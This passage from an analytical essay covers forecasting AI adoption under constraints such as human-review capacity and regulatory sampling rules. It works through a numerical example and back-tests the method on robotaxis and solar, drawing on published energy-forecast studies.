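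Adoption in this example is the share of cases that AI decides. The share is 2% in year 0 and doubles every year, so it reaches 64% in year 5. The doubling can't continue into year 6, because the share would pass 100%.

The jurisdictions that have approved AI contain 10% of the market in year 0 and 80% in year 5. If one reviewer can check 18,000 cases a year, the trend would require about 3,600 reviewers by year 5. The country starts with about 280 reviewers, enough for 5% of cases, and their number grows by 30% a year, to about 1,030 in year 5.

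| Year | Trend | Market in approving jurisdictions | Ceiling set by reviewers | Forecast if they check every case | Forecast if they check one in five from year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 20% | 6.5% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 8% | 35% | 8.5% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 16% | 50% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 4 | 32% | 65% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 32% |
| 5 | 64% | 80% | 18.6% | 18.6% | 64% |

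Adoption follows the trend exactly until year 2, so the adoption record shows no sign of a slowdown. From year 3 there are too few reviewers. If they still have to check every case in year 5, AI decides 18.6% of cases instead of 64%.

Once review is the binding constraint, any trend growth rate above about 56% a year leads to the same 18.6% in year 5. The result depends much more on how fast the number of reviewers grows. It is 12% if that number grows by 20% a year and 27% if it grows by 40%. A forecaster with limited time would learn more from studying the supply of reviewers than from refining the trend.

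### Who could relax the review requirement

Employers could train more reviewers, but they would have to start early. If training takes two years, reviewers needed in year 3 must begin in year 1, when existing reviewers still have more than a third of their time free. Few employers would see a reason to pay for training then.

Regulators could make a much larger difference by letting reviewers check only a sample of cases. Checking one case in five, starting in year 4, multiplies the review ceiling by five, to 71% that year and 93% the next, and adoption returns to the trend. AI suppliers and their customers would gain most from this change, but regulators would take the blame for mistakes.

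How risky the change looks depends on which mistakes the regulator counts. Suppose AI and people each get 1% of cases wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the AI's errors in the cases they check. The table shows the errors that remain in year 5.

| | Reviewers check every AI decision | Reviewers check one in five |
|---|---|---|
| Cases decided by AI | 18.6 million | 64 million |
| AI errors that remain | 37,000 | 538,000 |
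| Errors in cases decided by people | 814,000 | 360,000 |
| Total | 851,000 | 898,000 |

Without the rule, the number of remaining AI errors rises more than fourteenfold, but total errors rise by only about 5%. A regulator who expects newspapers to report the AI errors will probably keep the rule, even though patients would be nearly as safe without it.

Evidence on how well the checks work could change the regulator's mind. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to test AI agents together with their human overseers, cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The paper therefore measures the success rate of human review or states it as an assumption. Such measurements might show that the checks add little, or that they catch serious errors and should stay.

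Companies may cut back on checking sooner where the law lets them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that computing keeps making automation cheaper, while scarce expertise and slow feedback make checking more expensive. On this account, companies that are short of checkers deploy AI without checking its work instead of waiting. This is plausible for office work, but less so where a company could lose its licence.

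Reviewers can also relax the constraint by checking less carefully. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that review capacity doesn't expand just because AI agents write more code. It warns that even careful people have a reason to review superficially when the consequences of a missed error feel remote. If reviewers in the example spend half as long on each case, the ceiling for year 5 doubles to 37%, even if the rules stay the same.

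### Reporting the probabilities

If the rule is equally likely to change or to stay, the average forecast for year 5 is 41% (0.5 × 18.6 + 0.5 × 64). A company that prepared for 41% would have more than twice the capacity it needed if the rule stayed, but only about two thirds of what it needed if the rule changed. The forecast should therefore give both outcomes and their probabilities.

A forecaster can start from even odds, then adjust them based on how often regulators have relaxed similar checks within five years and whether the current rules already contain a timetable. A schedule like the one in Utah's pilot for AI prescriptions would justify odds well above even.

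The 64% outcome also depends on demand continuing to grow while customers wait. If demand instead grows only through use, adoption can at most double each year from its actual level.

| Rule change | Year 5 if demand builds up during the wait | Year 5 if demand grows only through use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| One case in five from year 5 | 64% | 29% |
| One case in five from year 4 | 64% | 44% |

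Delaying the rule change by one year lowers forecast adoption by 0 to 15 percentage points, depending on what we assume about demand. Waiting lists would help show which assumption is closer to the truth.

### Where the procedure can mislead

A ceiling can affect adoption even when it isn't the lowest one. In the example, approval is never the lowest ceiling, but adoption doubles from year 0 to year 1 only because the share of the market in approving jurisdictions doubles. Within those jurisdictions, AI decides 20% of cases in both years. For national adoption to stay on the trend until year 5, AI would have to decide 80% of cases there (64 ÷ 80). If it still decided only 23%, as in year 2, national adoption in year 5 would be about 18% even with unlimited reviewers. The forecaster should check what has been driving the trend before extending it.

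People also find substitutes for whatever is scarce. For example, Barnard notes that battery makers have moved towards designs that need no nickel or cobalt. A regulator might let pharmacists do checks that only doctors could do before. Patients might ask an ordinary chatbot instead of submitting a case, so AI use would grow without being counted in the chosen unit of adoption.

As with solar, each extra ceiling makes the result more likely to be too low, even when the individual estimates are right on average. Suppose the forecaster adds three more ceilings, each of which is really 25% in year 5 but is equally likely to be estimated at 15% or 35%. The chance that at least one of the three estimates is 15% is 87.5% (1 − 0.5³), so the average forecast falls from 18.6% to 15.4%, although none of the three actual ceilings would have limited adoption.

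To reduce this bias, the forecaster can keep only the ceilings with clear evidence, such as a count of reviewers or a delay that has already occurred somewhere. The forecaster can also rerun the forecast with one ceiling removed at a time to show how much the result depends on each. Readers need to know if removing one doubtful estimate triples the result.

### Robotaxis as they looked in 2015

Nobody ran a driverless taxi service in 2015, so there was no adoption trend to extend. The best available figures came from ordinary taxis. A New York taxi drove about 70,000 miles a year. If 40% of those miles were empty, as was common, it carried passengers for 42,000. Serving 10% of the roughly three trillion miles that Americans drive each year would therefore take about seven million robotaxis.

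The number of cities with service would have been the main limit on reaching that number. In early 2016, Christiano bet on service in ten US cities by July 2023, and San Francisco had about 2,000 taxis at the time. Ten fleets of that size would have 20,000 cars and carry passengers for 840 million miles a year, or 0.03% of the national total.

That would have been too optimistic, since Waymo's share is only about 0.005% even in late 2026. But the estimate is far closer than the published forecasts of 10–25% of all cars by 2030. Taxi data would also have given a more realistic figure for empty miles than the one RethinkX cited.

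The procedure would not have shown when the cars would be able to drive themselves, so a forecaster would have needed a separate estimate for that, with a wide range. The procedure might also have led to the wrong explanation, because regulation was an obvious concern in 2015 and high fares and expensive cars were easier to overlook.

Hindsight makes this back-test look better than it should. A forecaster in 2015 could just as reasonably have modeled expansion on Uber, which had reached well over 50 US cities in about four years. Uber could expand that quickly because its drivers supplied the cars. Step 3 should bring out this difference, but a hurried forecaster could miss it.

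### Solar as it looked in 2015

Solar power supplied about 1% of the world's electricity in 2015, and its share had been growing very fast. Extending that growth gives about 12% for 2023, but the actual share was 5.3%.

Step 4 would have ruled out several supposed limits. Silicon plants were quick to build, so a shortage was unlikely to last until 2023. Solar already supplied about 6% of Germany's electricity and 8% of Italy's, so there was little reason to doubt that other grids could reach those levels. A cautious forecaster who took Italy's share as the world's ceiling would have predicted 8%, and one who set no grid limit would have predicted 12%.

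Both figures are too high, but the International Energy Agency's 2015 projection was too low by a similar factor. The agency expected additions of 50 GW a year, which over eight years would have raised total capacity from roughly 230 GW to 630 GW, implying a share of about 2%. Actual capacity at the end of 2023 was 1,600 GW.

Solar's share grew by about 22% a year after 2015, rather than the 36% the trend implied. No single ceiling explains the slowdown. Some governments reduced their support, including China in 2018, and rapid percentage growth is harder to maintain as an industry grows. A forecaster can't represent a gradual slowdown like this by taking the lowest of several ceilings, and so also has to consider how growth rates usually change as a technology spreads.

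### Published tests of constrained forecasts

*Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, by Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, provides one of the most direct comparisons. It uses data up to 2015 to predict each technology's share of world electricity in 2023.

| Method | Solar | Onshore wind |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 12% | 13% |
| Logistic curve with a fitted ceiling | 1.5% | 5% |
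| Their model, PROLONG | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Actual share | 5.3% | 7% |

PROLONG accounts for constraints without listing them, by using the experience of countries that adopted wind or solar early. In those countries, land shortages, local opposition and grid problems have already slowed growth. Jakhmola and colleagues found that growth there often settles at a fairly steady pace after its first peak, with new surges when policies change. They simulated 13,000 worlds of 150 countries each and trained a model to predict global growth from incomplete national records.

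The method also did better than simple curves for nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones. The comparison favours PROLONG somewhat, because the researchers tried several versions for each technology and kept the best performer. They also note that industry forecasts based on actual projects are usually more accurate over less than five years.

For AI, the equivalent would be to study the first places or companies to allow a particular use and see how growth changed after the initial surge. A forecast could then include the gradual slowdown that a list of ceilings leaves out. This would work better for AI in hospitals, where many countries face similar decisions, than for a use that nobody has tried yet.

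Older forecasts also erred in both directions. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) extrapolated annual growth of 42.5% for solar and 2.6% for total energy, which put solar at 20% of the world's energy by 2027. That path implies about 8% in 2024, while Wagenvoort puts the actual share at 2.4%, using a slightly different measure of energy. The paper contrasted its extrapolation with an International Energy Agency scenario in which solar reached 16% of electricity in 2050, a level PROLONG's median projection reaches around 2035.

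The limits in large energy models have generally been too strict. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, a 2.6% annual fall reduces costs by 23%, while a 15% annual fall reduces them by 80%.

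Way and colleagues partly blame minimum costs and caps on construction that modellers added without good evidence. They accept that models need some limits, because without them falling costs can make modelled solar grow implausibly fast. But Wagenvoort describes a limit that was too strict. Several scenarios capped the growth in renewables' share of world electricity at 1.4 percentage points a year from 2020, but the share has actually grown by more than 1.5 points a year since 2022.

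Wilson (2015) suggests a simple check for such caps. Energy technologies that grow to a larger scale have generally taken longer to do so. This relationship is consistent, so a forecaster can compare a model's results with it. When Wilson applied this check to one widely used energy model, the growth it projected for low-carbon technologies looked generally conservative.

Omitting constraints has also caused large errors. Using data up to 1974, Wagenvoort's statistical model predicts about 11,000 terawatt-hours of nuclear energy for 2024, more than four times the actual amount. The same model does reasonably well with data up to 1984, by which time growth had slowed following the Three Mile Island accident. Public opposition and stricter safety rules were hard to see in the earlier growth data, but a forecaster who asked what could stop new reactors might have considered them.

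The Federation of American Scientists' *Barriers to Building* describes a more recent case in US clean energy. Even before Congress cut federal incentives, companies built less than forecasters had projected because of slow grid connections, local restrictions and supply shortages. Large transmission projects often take 7 to 15 years, so a forecaster could have anticipated part of this shortfall from lead times alone.

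These studies mostly concern energy, and none tests a forecast that takes the lowest of several separately estimated ceilings. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgartner, Way and colleagues) criticises forecasters for fitting models too closely to past data and adding arbitrary assumptions. Both criticisms could apply to an AI forecast with seven ceilings and three years of data. Until someone tests such forecasts, publishing the unconstrained trend beside the constrained result would at least let readers compare the two later.

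### Signs that a constraint is starting to bind

Queues can grow before adoption slows. If cases arrive at random and the time needed to check them varies, the average wait for a single reviewer is roughly:

Wait = time per check × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the reviewer's time in use. The table applies the formula to the example, with each reviewer handling a separate queue.

| Year | Adoption | Reviewers' time in use | Average wait, as a multiple of the time per check |
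|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | On trend | 40% | 0.7 |
| 1 | On trend | 62% | 1.6 |
| 2 | On trend | 95% | 18 |

The wait increases elevenfold between years 1 and 2, while adoption is still exactly on trend. If reviewers share one queue, they can keep waits shorter until they are almost fully busy, so longer waits give a later warning. In year 3, customers submit 16 million cases and reviewers can check 11 million. The five million left unchecked would take about four months to clear at the next year's capacity, even if no new cases arrived.

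Rising prices for the scarce input are another sign. In the example, reviewers' pay would rise faster than that of people with similar qualifications, and companies might pay extra for quick checks. Electricity prices also rise when power lines are full. Resources for the Future's *Power Delayed* estimates that delays in building transmission lines increase congestion on the US grid by 14%, and delays in building power plants increase it by 7%. Both kinds of delay make electricity scarcer and more expensive.

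A high price shows that something is scarce now, but not how long the shortage will last. Lithium prices rose roughly tenfold between early 2021 and late 2022, then fell by more than 80% by 2024 as mines expanded and demand grew more slowly than expected. A forecaster who treated lithium as a fixed limit on electric cars when prices peaked would have been wrong within two years.

Idle capacity in one input helps identify which other input is scarce. In year 4 of the example, AI suppliers could handle 32 million cases but receive only 14.3 million, so 55% of their capacity is unused. If cases are also waiting for review, reviewers are the likely constraint. If none are waiting, the cause is more likely to be weak demand or missing approvals, and hiring reviewers would not help.

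A shrinking queue can also be misleading. Reviewers may have caught up, or they may have started approving cases without reading them properly. Forecasters can tell the difference by tracking how long each check takes and how many deliberately planted errors reviewers catch.
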